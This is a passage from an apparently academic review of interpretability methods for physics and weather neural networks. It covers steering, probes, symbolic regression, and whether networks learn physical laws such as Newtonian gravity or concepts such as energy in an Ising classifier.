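Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, measured the effect of steering GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting model. GraphCast underpredicts the deepening (fall in central pressure) of storms that intensify quickly. They used features that MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) had extracted with a sparse autoencoder in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. One feature was associated with convection and another with low-level rotation. In forecasts of seven tropical cyclones, Gu and Last scaled the part of each feature's activity that exceeded its normal, storm-free level.

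Removing this excess reduced the predicted deepening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. Removing control features that were active just as often around the globe changed the predicted deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was almost nothing to remove. Pushing equally hard in random directions would be a better control. Gu and Last did this only for a group of three convection features and don't report the resulting pressure changes.

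Amplifying the rotation feature cut the median pressure error from 6.5 to 2.5 hPa when Gu and Last chose the strength for each storm using only the other six storms. The same procedure with the convection feature raised the error from 6.4 to 7.4 hPa, although choosing the best strength for each storm in hindsight had cut it by a median of 51%.

The success with rotation is good evidence that this steering influences the forecast, but weak evidence about how it does so. GraphCast nearly always makes these storms too weak, so any push that deepens them moderately will reduce the error. A simple statistical correction, which added the average deepening that GraphCast missed in the other storms, did slightly better, with a median error of 2.3 hPa.

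A feature can influence a model's predictions without having a physical meaning. Gu and Last removed a feature that is active at the same points of GraphCast's computational grid whatever the weather. This raised the error in two-day forecasts of a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern by 19%. Removing a rotation feature had little effect on this global measure.

### Direction of motion in video encoders

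In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found a quantity that was much harder to steer. They studied video encoders, which convert a video into internal activity but do not generate video. Their test clips showed a single ball moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds.

Linear probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could reliably decode its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Before that point, the signals for direction depended on where the ball was in the frame. A probe fitted to one half of the frame started to work on the other half only after that point. Probes that separated physically possible events from impossible ones improved sharply at the same depth. On other benchmarks, however, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that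 information about physical plausibility was easiest to decode about three quarters of the way through.

Joseph and colleagues used repeated deletion, much as in *Amnesic Probing*, to estimate how widely the network spreads its encoding of direction. Each probe used two dimensions because it predicted both the sine and cosine of the angle. Near the transition, the probes failed after roughly 40 to 50 dimensions were deleted. The researchers then edited the activity so that a chosen number of these probes all predicted 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe fitted to other videos. Before steering, the separate probe's predictions were on average 82.9° from the target. Steering with one to five probes left an error above 50°, while steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9°.

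The need for 20 probes does not mean that steering requires 40 dimensions. Suppose 20 pairs of neurons each hold a copy of the sine and cosine, and a new probe averages over all the pairs. Changing one pair moves the average only a twentieth of the way to the target. Changing all the pairs together moves it the whole way, but this is still a change along a single direction in the layer's activity.

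The same holds for any linear probe. Let μ₀ and μ₉₀ be the average activity for balls moving at 0° and 90°, and W the probe's weights. Adding μ₉₀ − μ₀ to the activity changes the probe's output by

$$W(\mu_{90} - \mu_0)$$

which is exactly the difference between its average outputs for the two groups. One direction is therefore enough to move the average output from one angle to the other, no matter how many neurons share the information. The directions that Joseph and colleagues took from their probes are less efficient because a probe relies most on the least noisy copies and can leave the others almost unchanged.

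Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with the simple steering of Walrus and attribute the difference to the models' training data and tasks. The steering method could also explain it, since Fear and colleagues steered Walrus using a difference between averages. Applying the same method to both models would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Consequences for single neurons

Many individual neurons in the video encoders did respond to direction. Their activity followed a smooth curve,

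$$z = b + g\cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

where θ is the ball's direction and φ the direction to which the neuron responds most. The preferred directions of different neurons covered the full circle. A neuron that prefers motion to the right gives the same value for motion straight up and straight down, so no single neuron of this type can determine the direction. Its Pearson correlation with the angle, written as a number from 0° to 360°, is zero if all directions are equally common. A researcher who compared each neuron with the angle would conclude that it had nothing to do with direction. Comparing it with the sine and cosine would avoid this mistake.

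Individual neurons can be poor indicators of even simpler properties. MacMillan and Ouellette compared their cyclone feature, which combines many neurons, with one of the most informative neurons in the same layer of GraphCast. Over three years of data, the feature closely matched where cyclones occurred, but the neuron was mostly uninformative.

A neuron-by-neuron search like that of Manning-Coe and colleagues can therefore find a quantity, but a failed search is not evidence that the network lacks it.

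### Steering that only a probe detects

Joseph and colleagues used a probe at the steered layer to measure the effect of steering. Their result shows that they changed the representation of direction, but not that anything later in the network depended on it. This limitation is stronger in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026), because the same probe supplied the steering direction and measured the result. Alam fitted the probe to separate possible from impossible events in the video encoder VideoMAE, then steered along the probe's weights. With a steering coefficient of α = 5, the probe classified every test video as impossible, and with α = −5, it classified every one as possible.

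Strong enough steering would produce this outcome whatever the network had learned, because adding αw/‖w‖ to the activity, where w is the vector of the probe's weights, raises the probe's pre-activation output by α‖w‖. The probe was also only about 70% accurate, and before steering it classified roughly 75% of the test videos as impossible, although only half of them were.

The evidence does not support Alam's further conclusion that the effect is localised. The push worked in layers 0 to 5 but not in layers 6 to 11. However, the probe was at layer 5, which later layers cannot affect, so it could not have detected pushes in layers 6 to 11. Probe accuracy does not suggest localisation either, since it was nearly the same in layer 0 (69.8%) and layer 5 (70.1%). VideoMAE generated no video in this experiment, so the result does not show that its predictions became more or less physical.

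Editing a network's internal activity can completely change a probe's reading without a matching change in the network's output. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks to predict one-dimensional views of two moving discs. They edited the activity so that a linear probe read exactly the new position they wanted for one disc, but the disc did not move in the predicted view. They scored edits on a scale from −1, where the changed part of the output matches the original scene, to +1, where it matches the edited one. The best edit using the linear probe scored −0.10. A separate network that converted the desired positions directly into internal activity scored +0.59, so a suitable internal state existed, but edits along the probe's directions did not reach it.

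In the board game Othello, by contrast, the same kind of probe-based edit scored +0.82 when the researchers flipped one piece and checked which moves the network then predicted. They suggest that a network has to summarise the game as a board to predict legal moves, but can predict the next view of the discs by shifting recent views, without computing positions. To test this, they required a network to store its summary before it was given the viewpoint of the next frame. In a version with coarser views, the score for probe-based edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

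Kneifl and colleagues avoided the problem by checking the generated video itself, in which the ball changed direction.

### Layers that are readable and layers that matter

A probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of where an intervention will have the largest effect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared probe accuracy with intervention effects in three video generators. It used linear probes to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones. The probes did no better than chance on the compressed videos that the models receive, but averaged about 81% accuracy inside the Wan model. Accuracy was highest in intermediate to late blocks, such as block 22 of 30 in Wan.

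Esmati and colleagues measured each block's influence by adding random noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video. They then passed the finished video back through the model and used the probes to score how implausible it had become. In Wan, noise in blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, while LTX was sensitive in both early and late blocks but less so in between. In all three models, the blocks with the best probe scores were not the ones where noise had the largest effect.

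Esmati and colleagues infer that the models establish physical structure early and that it is easiest to decode later. But their noise test doesn't isolate physics. Noise in an early block passes through many later blocks, which can amplify it and degrade the picture in ways unrelated to physics. The probes might then score a video as implausible because it looks unlike the videos they were fitted to. Measuring how much sharpness or colour accuracy is lost when noise is added to each block would show whether physical plausibility follows a different pattern. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational and their causal evidence as partial.

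Brodjian and colleagues' Othello network gives cleaner evidence that the choice of layer matters, because the game's rules determine the correct output after each edit. Edits to the network's representation of the board worked best after the fourth and fifth of its eight blocks. They failed from the sixth onward, apparently because the network had already used the board to work out the legal moves. A researcher steering energy in a physics model would face the same problem, so a failed edit at the layer with the best probe score would not rule out a successful one at an earlier layer.

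## Encoding a quantity and having learned the law

Probes and interventions test whether a network carries or uses the value of a single quantity. A physical law relates several quantities to one another. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A network can accurately encode the force on every planet in its training data without following this law. It might use one rule for small orbits and another for large ones, or a rule that works only when every star has the same mass. To test for the law, a researcher has to change the masses or the distance, or give the network a new task that depends on them, and check whether its answers change as the law requires.

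### A transformer trained on orbits

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which gave accurate predictions but no explanation. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws that also apply to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) modelled a test on this history in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict orbits, and then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

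The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. It received the successive positions of the sun and planets, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and predicted the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

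Many different rules can fit a small data set, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise according to a planet's state, meaning its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses. Their inductive bias probe has six steps:

1. Choose a random weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state.
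2. Compute this sum at one point in each of 100 orbits, which gives a data set of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these examples, meaning train it further on the new task.
4. Repeat with other weighted sums until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, and run all of them on the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the copies' predictions are on average.
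6. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If $m_k(x)$ is the prediction of copy k for input x, the distance in step 5 is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\big(m_k(x_i) - m_k(x_j)\big)^2$$

If a copy had learned its weighted sum exactly, its predictions for two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ would differ by $w_k \cdot (s_i - s_j)$, where $w_k$ is the list of weights. The distance between predictions would then be small for similar states and large for different ones. But the transformer's copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

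One objection is that the transformer, unlike the oracle, was not given the masses and so could not have known the full state. The planets in the main data set have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, so a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and is almost impossible to infer from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection by training a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move visibly. They also made the task easier by providing two labelled points on every orbit in the test. The results were still poor, so missing information about the masses cannot fully explain them.

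Their results for Othello are another reason for caution. The probe gives two scores, each with a maximum of 1. The first measures whether predictions agree when two sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the second measures whether they differ when the boards differ. A transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when both were then trained to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained one was 95.6% accurate and the other 75.4%. Pretraining had clearly taught the transformer something useful about the board, even though both its scores were lower. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about the state.

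### The force laws behind its predictions

Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on force. They fine-tuned it on the true force vectors for 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law implied by its predictions, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the predictions and got a different formula each time.

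| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are more likely to be failed fits than laws of any kind. Three of them do not contain the distance r. If the masses are in units of our sun's mass, either the second or the fifth formula is practically constant, depending on which symbol stands for the planet. The forces also vary more than a billionfold across the simulated systems, and fine-tuning minimised the squared error, so the transformer could get most of the weak forces badly wrong while barely increasing that error. The solar-system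 test avoids this last problem because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of one.

As a check, they applied the same symbolic regression to an oracle that predicted the force in each new case by averaging the forces from the two labelled cases with the most similar states. The regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the method works when the predicted forces are nearly correct. But the oracle contains no law of gravitation, and it would fail for a planet much further out than any labelled case. So even if the method had recovered Newton's law from the transformer, this would have shown only that the transformer's predictions agreed with the law over the range of the data.

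In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at about 2% of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, although Newton's law appears throughout their training text. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but the test still illustrates that a model can be able to state a law without recognising where it applies.

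All of these tests examine what a network does after further training or prompting, so they do not show whether the original transformer computed the force while predicting orbits. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the true one. This suggests that the orbit transformer may likewise have kept only the information it needed to continue an orbit.

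### Three built-in assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the transformer's design and propose three changes. The first concerns rounding. The transformer treated the 7,000 possible values of a coordinate as separate symbols with random initial embeddings, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. In experiments on simple oscillations, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall followed

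$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where V is the number of symbols and D the number of training positions. With 10,000 positions, this gives an R² of 0.99 for 128 symbols but only 0.87 for 1,024.

Liu and colleagues probably overstate the problem when they argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot compute the distance to the sun, let alone the force. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have encoded accurate positions in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear.

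Using the actual coordinates as inputs removed the rounding problem, but small errors accumulated, and predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. The second change was to add noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. It then predicted orbits more accurately than the best symbol-based network for every amount of training data.

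These two changes did not produce a precise encoding of the force. That required the third change, which was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. For a short time step h, these are enough to predict the next one:

$$\mathbf r_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_{i-1} + h^2\,\mathbf a(\mathbf r_i), \qquad \mathbf a(\mathbf r) = -\frac{GM\,\mathbf r}{\lvert \mathbf r\rvert^3}$$

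Here **a** is the acceleration due to gravity and M is the mass of the sun. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse, using the best layer in each case.

| Positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, because they think the second fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, since a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

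The scores are weaker evidence for two different methods than these names suggest. Both GM and the planet's mass equal 1 throughout the data, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which both networks receive. Rearranging the formula above also gives

$$\mathbf a(\mathbf r_i) \approx \frac{\mathbf r_{i+1} - 2\mathbf r_i + \mathbf r_{i-1}}{h^2}$$

A linear probe could therefore find the approximate force in any layer that contains the next position and the last two, even if the network had predicted the next position by fitting an ellipse. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the sun. Forces in the data range from about 0.08 to 100, so these few close passes strongly affect R² and may account for much of the gap between 0.9 and 0.999. Conversely, two exact positions and the time between them determine the whole ellipse once GM is known, so it is unsurprising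 that a probe can partly decode the ellipse from the Newtonian network.

The third change also supplies some physics. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion is second-order, meaning a position and a velocity determine what happens next. However, they describe the change as a general assumption that the future depends on the recent past.

They concede that probes reveal only implicit knowledge, since the network does not output an equation, and that a researcher has to know in advance what to look for. They also say they are speculating when they suggest that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They did not repeat the fine-tuning tests of Vafa and colleagues, and they could not test how the force depends on mass because GM was fixed. Their results show that design choices affect how precisely a network encodes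 the force, but do not establish whether any of the networks learned the law of gravitation.

### Formulas recovered from inside networks

Other researchers have recovered correct physical formulas from a network's internal activity. In each case, they had supplied part of the answer through the task, the architecture or a list of candidate formulas.

Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks to decide whether two observations belong together, for example whether they come from the same orbit. Each network compresses its observation x into a single neuron with output f(x), and the pair's answer depends only on the difference:

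$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w\,(f(x) - f(x'))^2 + b\big)$$

To do well, f must have the same value for all observations of one orbit and different values for different orbits, as a conserved quantity does.

One task came from special relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds measure different times and positions for the same event. The networks recognised matching pairs with 92% accuracy. Wetzel and colleagues then fitted polynomials in the time t and position (x, y, z) to the neuron's output. A polynomial of degree one explained nothing, while one of degree two had an R² of 0.99. Its main terms were

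$$f \approx -87.4\,t^2 + 88.6\,x^2 + 88.6\,y^2 + 88.1\,z^2$$

This is a multiple of the spacetime interval, −t² + x² + y² + z², which is the same for all observers. When all events had the same interval, accuracy fell to 57%, close to chance, which suggests that the networks had nothing else to rely on.

For a planet orbiting a star, the neuron computed the angular momentum and did not correlate with the energy, although both are conserved. Wetzel and colleagues then gave all orbits the same angular momentum. The networks still succeeded, and the neuron now correlated strongly with the energy. No polynomial in position and velocity gave a clear formula, however, because the gravitational energy depends on 1/r. Only after the researchers added 1/r to the list of inputs did the regression find

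$$f \approx 46.2\,v_x^2 + 46.5\,v_y^2 - \frac{88.3}{r} + \text{other terms}$$

Most of the remainder was a constant and a multiple of the fixed angular momentum. The true energy is ½v² − 1/r, so the ratio of the v² coefficients to the 1/r coefficient should be 0.5 in magnitude, and here it is about 0.53.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows how the neuron's output depends on each input. The network must also use the neuron, which is the only route from the inputs to the answer. However, the task required the network to find something that stays constant along an orbit. The network learned the formula for that quantity, but it cannot predict where the planet will go next.

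In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues built a network called SciNet around a similar bottleneck. An encoder compresses a series of observations into a few neurons, and a decoder uses only these neurons to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. For a damped pendulum, they gave the bottleneck three neurons. One stored the damping, one stored the spring constant, and the third barely varied. For two colliding particles, they gave it one neuron, which stored the total angular momentum.

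In SciNet's best-known example, the network received the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth and predicted them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues provided two neurons and allowed each to change only by a fixed amount b per week:

$$r(t+1) = r(t) + b$$

After training, the neurons stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the sun. This resembles Copernicus's move to a sun-centred system, but the update rule had already excluded the Earth-centred angles. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards in the sky, so its direction from Earth cannot grow steadily. The angles around the sun do grow steadily, because the simulated planets moved in circles at constant speed. The researchers had thus supplied the form of the law of motion, and SciNet found variables that obey it.

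*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a repeat of the experiment with less of this help, in which the network learned its own rule for how the stored values change. The learned rates of change were constant, as they should be for uniform circular motion. The choice of two stored values also came from the results, since the error was much higher with one and hardly improved with three or four.

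According to the 2025 review by Wetzel and colleagues, which Iten co-wrote, the neurons in such a bottleneck are still hard to interpret unless the researcher can guess what they store. The review reports more progress with conserved quantities. Later methods handle noise better and can find several independent quantities at once. One of them, which starts from a system's differential equations, found a new conserved quantity in atmospheric chemistry that specialists later confirmed and generalised.

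The review also describes a network trained on 30 years of motion of the sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression on its internal force function gave a formula very close to Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues point out that this network's architecture imposed Newton's laws of motion. The network therefore had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance, whereas their transformer also had to find the laws of motion.

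### Matching a network to the liquid-drop model

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used an ordinary network without a narrow bottleneck but relied on a list of known formulas. Their networks predicted properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons Z and neutrons N. One property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to separate a nucleus into its protons and neutrons. The liquid-drop model, which treats the nucleus as a drop of dense fluid, gives it as

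$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z(Z-1)}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta$$

where A = N + Z. The terms represent the drop's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the imbalance between neutrons and protons, and a bonus or penalty δ that depends on whether N and Z are even or odd.

Kitouni and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the last hidden layer and compared the components with the values of each known term across all nuclei. The first component resembled the volume term and another resembled δ. A third had a staircase pattern like that of the nuclear shell model, which adds corrections to the liquid-drop formula. The network's accuracy depended mostly on a few components, so at least some of these matter for its predictions.

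The match with the volume term is not specific, because any component that grows steadily with the size of the nucleus would match both the volume and surface terms. If A is spread evenly from 0 to 300, the two terms have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Kitouni and colleagues used this measure, which is 1 for proportional quantities. The even-odd and staircase patterns are more distinctive, so those matches are more convincing. But this method can find only terms that are already on the list.

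Kitouni and colleagues then used symbolic regression to extract a formula from two of the components:

$$E_B = a_1\,(10^{-6}Z^2 - 0.09)\,\big[A + 2.5\sin(0.25 - 0.13N + 0.2Z)\big] + a_2\,0.97^{N} + b$$

The formula's typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the liquid-drop formula. Although it fits better, it is not a better law, because with the fitted constants each additional neutron raises the binding energy by more than 4,000 keV, however many neutrons the nucleus already has. Real nuclei cannot hold unlimited neutrons. The liquid-drop formula reflects this, because its imbalance term eventually outweighs the gain in volume. Kitouni and colleagues hope that such methods will help predict exotic nuclei that laboratories cannot make, but this formula would give wrong predictions for those nuclei.

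### Separating the two kinds of evidence

Probe scores and matches with known terms are evidence that a network encodes a quantity, not that it has learned the law. The transfer of probes to new scenes in the video experiments of Kneifl and colleagues is the same kind of evidence, because the laws of motion were the same in every scene. Fitting a formula to a bottleneck neuron also identifies how the quantity depends on the inputs, but only over the range of the data.

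Evidence that a network has learned a law has to come from its behaviour when conditions change. Probe scores cannot replace this evidence, since Liao and Cao's 12 networks had equal probe scores but very different accuracy once a shortcut stopped working. A failure under new conditions is still hard to interpret if it follows fine-tuning, as in the experiments of Vafa and colleagues, because the extra training may have caused it.

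The two-position network of Liu and colleagues would allow a more direct test of two laws. To test the law of motion, which relates force to acceleration, a researcher could double the encoded force inside the network. The predicted next position should then move towards the sun by about the original acceleration times the square of the time step. With their time step of 0.2, that is a shift of 0.04 for a planet at distance 1. To test the law of gravitation, the researcher could place planets at distances of 5 and 10, beyond the training maximum of 3.6, and check whether the encoded force at 10 is a quarter of the force at 5.

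## What it would take to say that a network has the concept of energy

A network can carry a signal for energy and make predictions that fit a physical law without having the concept of energy. Philosophers disagree about what more a concept requires. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes what concepts do rather than defining them. Someone who has learned a concept can tell fairly reliably what it applies to and can use it in new tasks. On this account, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

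An argument that starts from a neuron in the Ising classifier and ends with the concept of energy needs four premises:

1. The neuron's activity follows the energy.
2. No rival variable explains the match.
3. The network uses the signal.
4. The signal plays energy's role in new situations too, including ones where the network makes mistakes.

### Following the energy

Neurons in the last hidden layer of Manning-Coe and colleagues' classifier clearly satisfy the first premise, with correlations of about 0.99. But many other things satisfy it too. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how different fields use the word "representation". In the loosest sense, any internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The raw spins of a snapshot would then represent its energy, because they determine it.

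A stricter sense also requires the information to be in a usable format. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity but need much more processing by the brain before a simple decoder could read it. Similarly, no weighted sum of the spins gives the energy. A single neuron in the last hidden layer nearly matches the energy, which shows that the network has put it in a form the next layer could use directly.

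Freiesleben objects instead to the word "neuron", because he doubts that networks store human concepts in single units. The evidence he reviews for such units, which comes from image recognition, is weak. One method compares the part of an image that activates a unit with the part that people have labelled as, for example, an aeroplane. The best examples overlapped by only about 30%, and the method counted an overlap of 4% as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "aeroplane". In a follow-up study, removing matched units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average.

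The Ising neurons match their quantity far better than that, but removing one would probably change little, because nearly all 100 carry the same signal. Individual neurons would therefore fail the second half of Freiesleben's test, but the test need not apply to single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that carries the information, from its content, which is what the information is about. The content could still be energy if the vehicle were a direction across the whole layer rather than a single neuron.

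### Energy or border length

A researcher can separate energy from temperature, magnetisation and the class label by choosing suitable snapshots. The length of the borders between up and down spins is much harder to rule out as an alternative. On the 16 by 16 grid, E = −512 + 2u, where u is the number of unlike neighbouring pairs and therefore also the total length of these borders. "Computes the energy" and "measures border length" thus describe the same function, up to scale and zero point. Manning-Coe and colleagues point out this connection, and they included convolutional layers in their network to detect these borders.

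Correlations in these data cannot favour one description over the other, because every neuron correlates equally well with E and u. A neuron's partial correlation with energy given border length is undefined, since the formula gives zero divided by zero. Interventions on the same data cannot separate the two descriptions either, because replacing one snapshot's energy with another's also replaces its border length. Baker and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in the visual cortex, where some cells respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

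Energy and border length separate when the physics changes. The general formula for the Ising energy is

$$E = -J\sum_{\langle i,j \rangle}\sigma_i\sigma_j - hM = J(2u - 512) - hM$$

where the coupling J sets the strength and sign of the interaction between neighbours, h is an external magnetic field, and the second form is for the 16 by 16 grid. The classifier's data all have J = 1 and h = 0. The table shows what happens to five snapshots under other settings.

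| Snapshot | Border length | J = 1, h = 0 | J = −1, h = 0 | J = 1, h = 0.5 | J = −1, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spins up | 0 | −512 | +512 | −640 | +384 |
| All spins down | 0 | −512 | +512 | −384 | +640 |
| Two wide stripes | 32 | −448 | +448 | −448 | +448 |
| Eight isolated down spins | 32 | −448 | +448 | −568 | +328 |
| Checkerboard | 512 | +512 | −512 | +512 | −512 |

Reversing the coupling makes unlike neighbours lower the energy, so the checkerboard goes from the highest possible energy to the lowest while its borders stay the same. The field gives different energies to snapshots with the same amount of border, such as the stripes and the eight isolated spins.

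If we test the trained classifier on snapshots simulated with J = −1, its neurons cannot follow the new energy, because the classifier receives only the spins. A given picture always produces the same pre-activations, whatever coupling was used in the simulation. At the temperatures Manning-Coe and colleagues used, the average border length runs from about 2 to 160 with the original coupling and from about 350 to 510 with the reversed one. The classifier should switch from "ordered" to "disordered" at about 70, so if its signal keeps rising with border length, it will call every reversed-coupling snapshot disordered. A physicist who saw only the pictures and assumed the usual coupling would make the same mistake, so the failure would say little about whether the network has the concept of energy.

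A fair test has to give the network J and h as inputs. It also needs a new task, because a field with J = 1 removes the sharp transition between the phases. One option is to show the network two snapshots and have it pick the one that is more probable at the same temperature, which is always the one with the lower energy. Researchers could train the network on the first three settings in the table and test it on the fourth, which has both a reversed coupling and a field.

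A rule that ranks snapshots with shorter borders as more probable gives the right answers only for the first setting. Reversing the ranking when J is negative also handles the second setting, but not the other two. In the fourth, the coupling and the field can favour different snapshots. The reversed coupling favours unlike neighbours, which makes the energy of the stripes 64 units lower than that of the all-up snapshot, but the field lowers the energy of the all-up snapshot by 128 units, so the all-up snapshot is more probable. A network that got such cases right without training on them would be weighing borders and magnetisation as the energy formula requires. It might still keep the two separate until its last layer, so testing whether it has a single internal signal for energy would also require an intervention.

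Morishita and Todo's convolutional networks learned an energy that differs from the visible borders. But those networks were trained on scrambled snapshots, so the result does not show that a network trained on ordinary snapshots learns one too.

### Whether the existing classifier has either concept

The classifier has never been given a case in which energy and border length differ. One response is that its signal represents both, as the loosest sense of representation implies. Another is to look at what made the signal useful. The network was trained to classify snapshots as above or below the critical temperature, and border length helps with that only because it determines the energy. If the simulation had used the reversed coupling, training would have favoured a network that classifies snapshots with long borders as ordered.

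This is a reasonable argument for calling the signal "energy", but it is about the training process. The finished network would still treat long borders as a sign of disorder if someone reversed the coupling. "Border length" does not fit perfectly either, because someone with that concept could apply it to a larger picture or to one with three shades, but the classifier accepts only 256 spins with two values each.

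The more cautious conclusion is that the classifier has neither concept, and computes a function that both describe correctly for one kind of input. "Energy" is still a convenient name for that function in a physics paper, as long as nobody uses the name to predict what the network would do with a different coupling.

### Use in a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the view that an internal state often gets its content from its role in a computation. It adopts three criteria. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

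Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple circuit solves it by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two results. The variable for the second pair represents "these two are the same" because of what sets its value and what depends on it. If someone forces it to "different" when the objects are the same, the circuit gives the wrong answer. The example is close to the Ising case, since the energy of two neighbouring spins depends only on whether they are the same. In earlier work, Geiger and others found this circuit in a trained neural network, but only after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, which means describing its activity by weighted sums of neurons instead of individual neurons.

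A serious difficulty for this view is how much freedom to allow in such redescriptions. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others (2025) showing that, if the mappings between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. A classifier that sorted snapshots in an entirely different way could then count as using the energy, if it gave the same answers.

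Geiger and colleagues accept this result. They argue that even a very contrived mapping is a genuine implementation, because it tells a researcher how to control the network, though it may be a poor explanation. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the most contrived cases. This problem affects the Ising classifier less than most networks, because its energy signal is visible in single neurons without any mapping. Energy and border length still cannot be separated on this view, because each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. An algorithm written in terms of energy is therefore a relabelled version of one written in terms of border length.

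They also concede that a causal role is not enough for every purpose. To predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs, or after further training, a researcher needs to know whether it handles new cases with the same internal variables. That is most of what matters for the concept of energy, because physicists apply it to systems they have never seen.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

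Baker and colleagues illustrate why mistakes matter with the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to outlets, its activity carries information about "a face or an outlet", and by that standard the response is never wrong. To call the response a mistake, we have to assume that the area's function is to detect faces.

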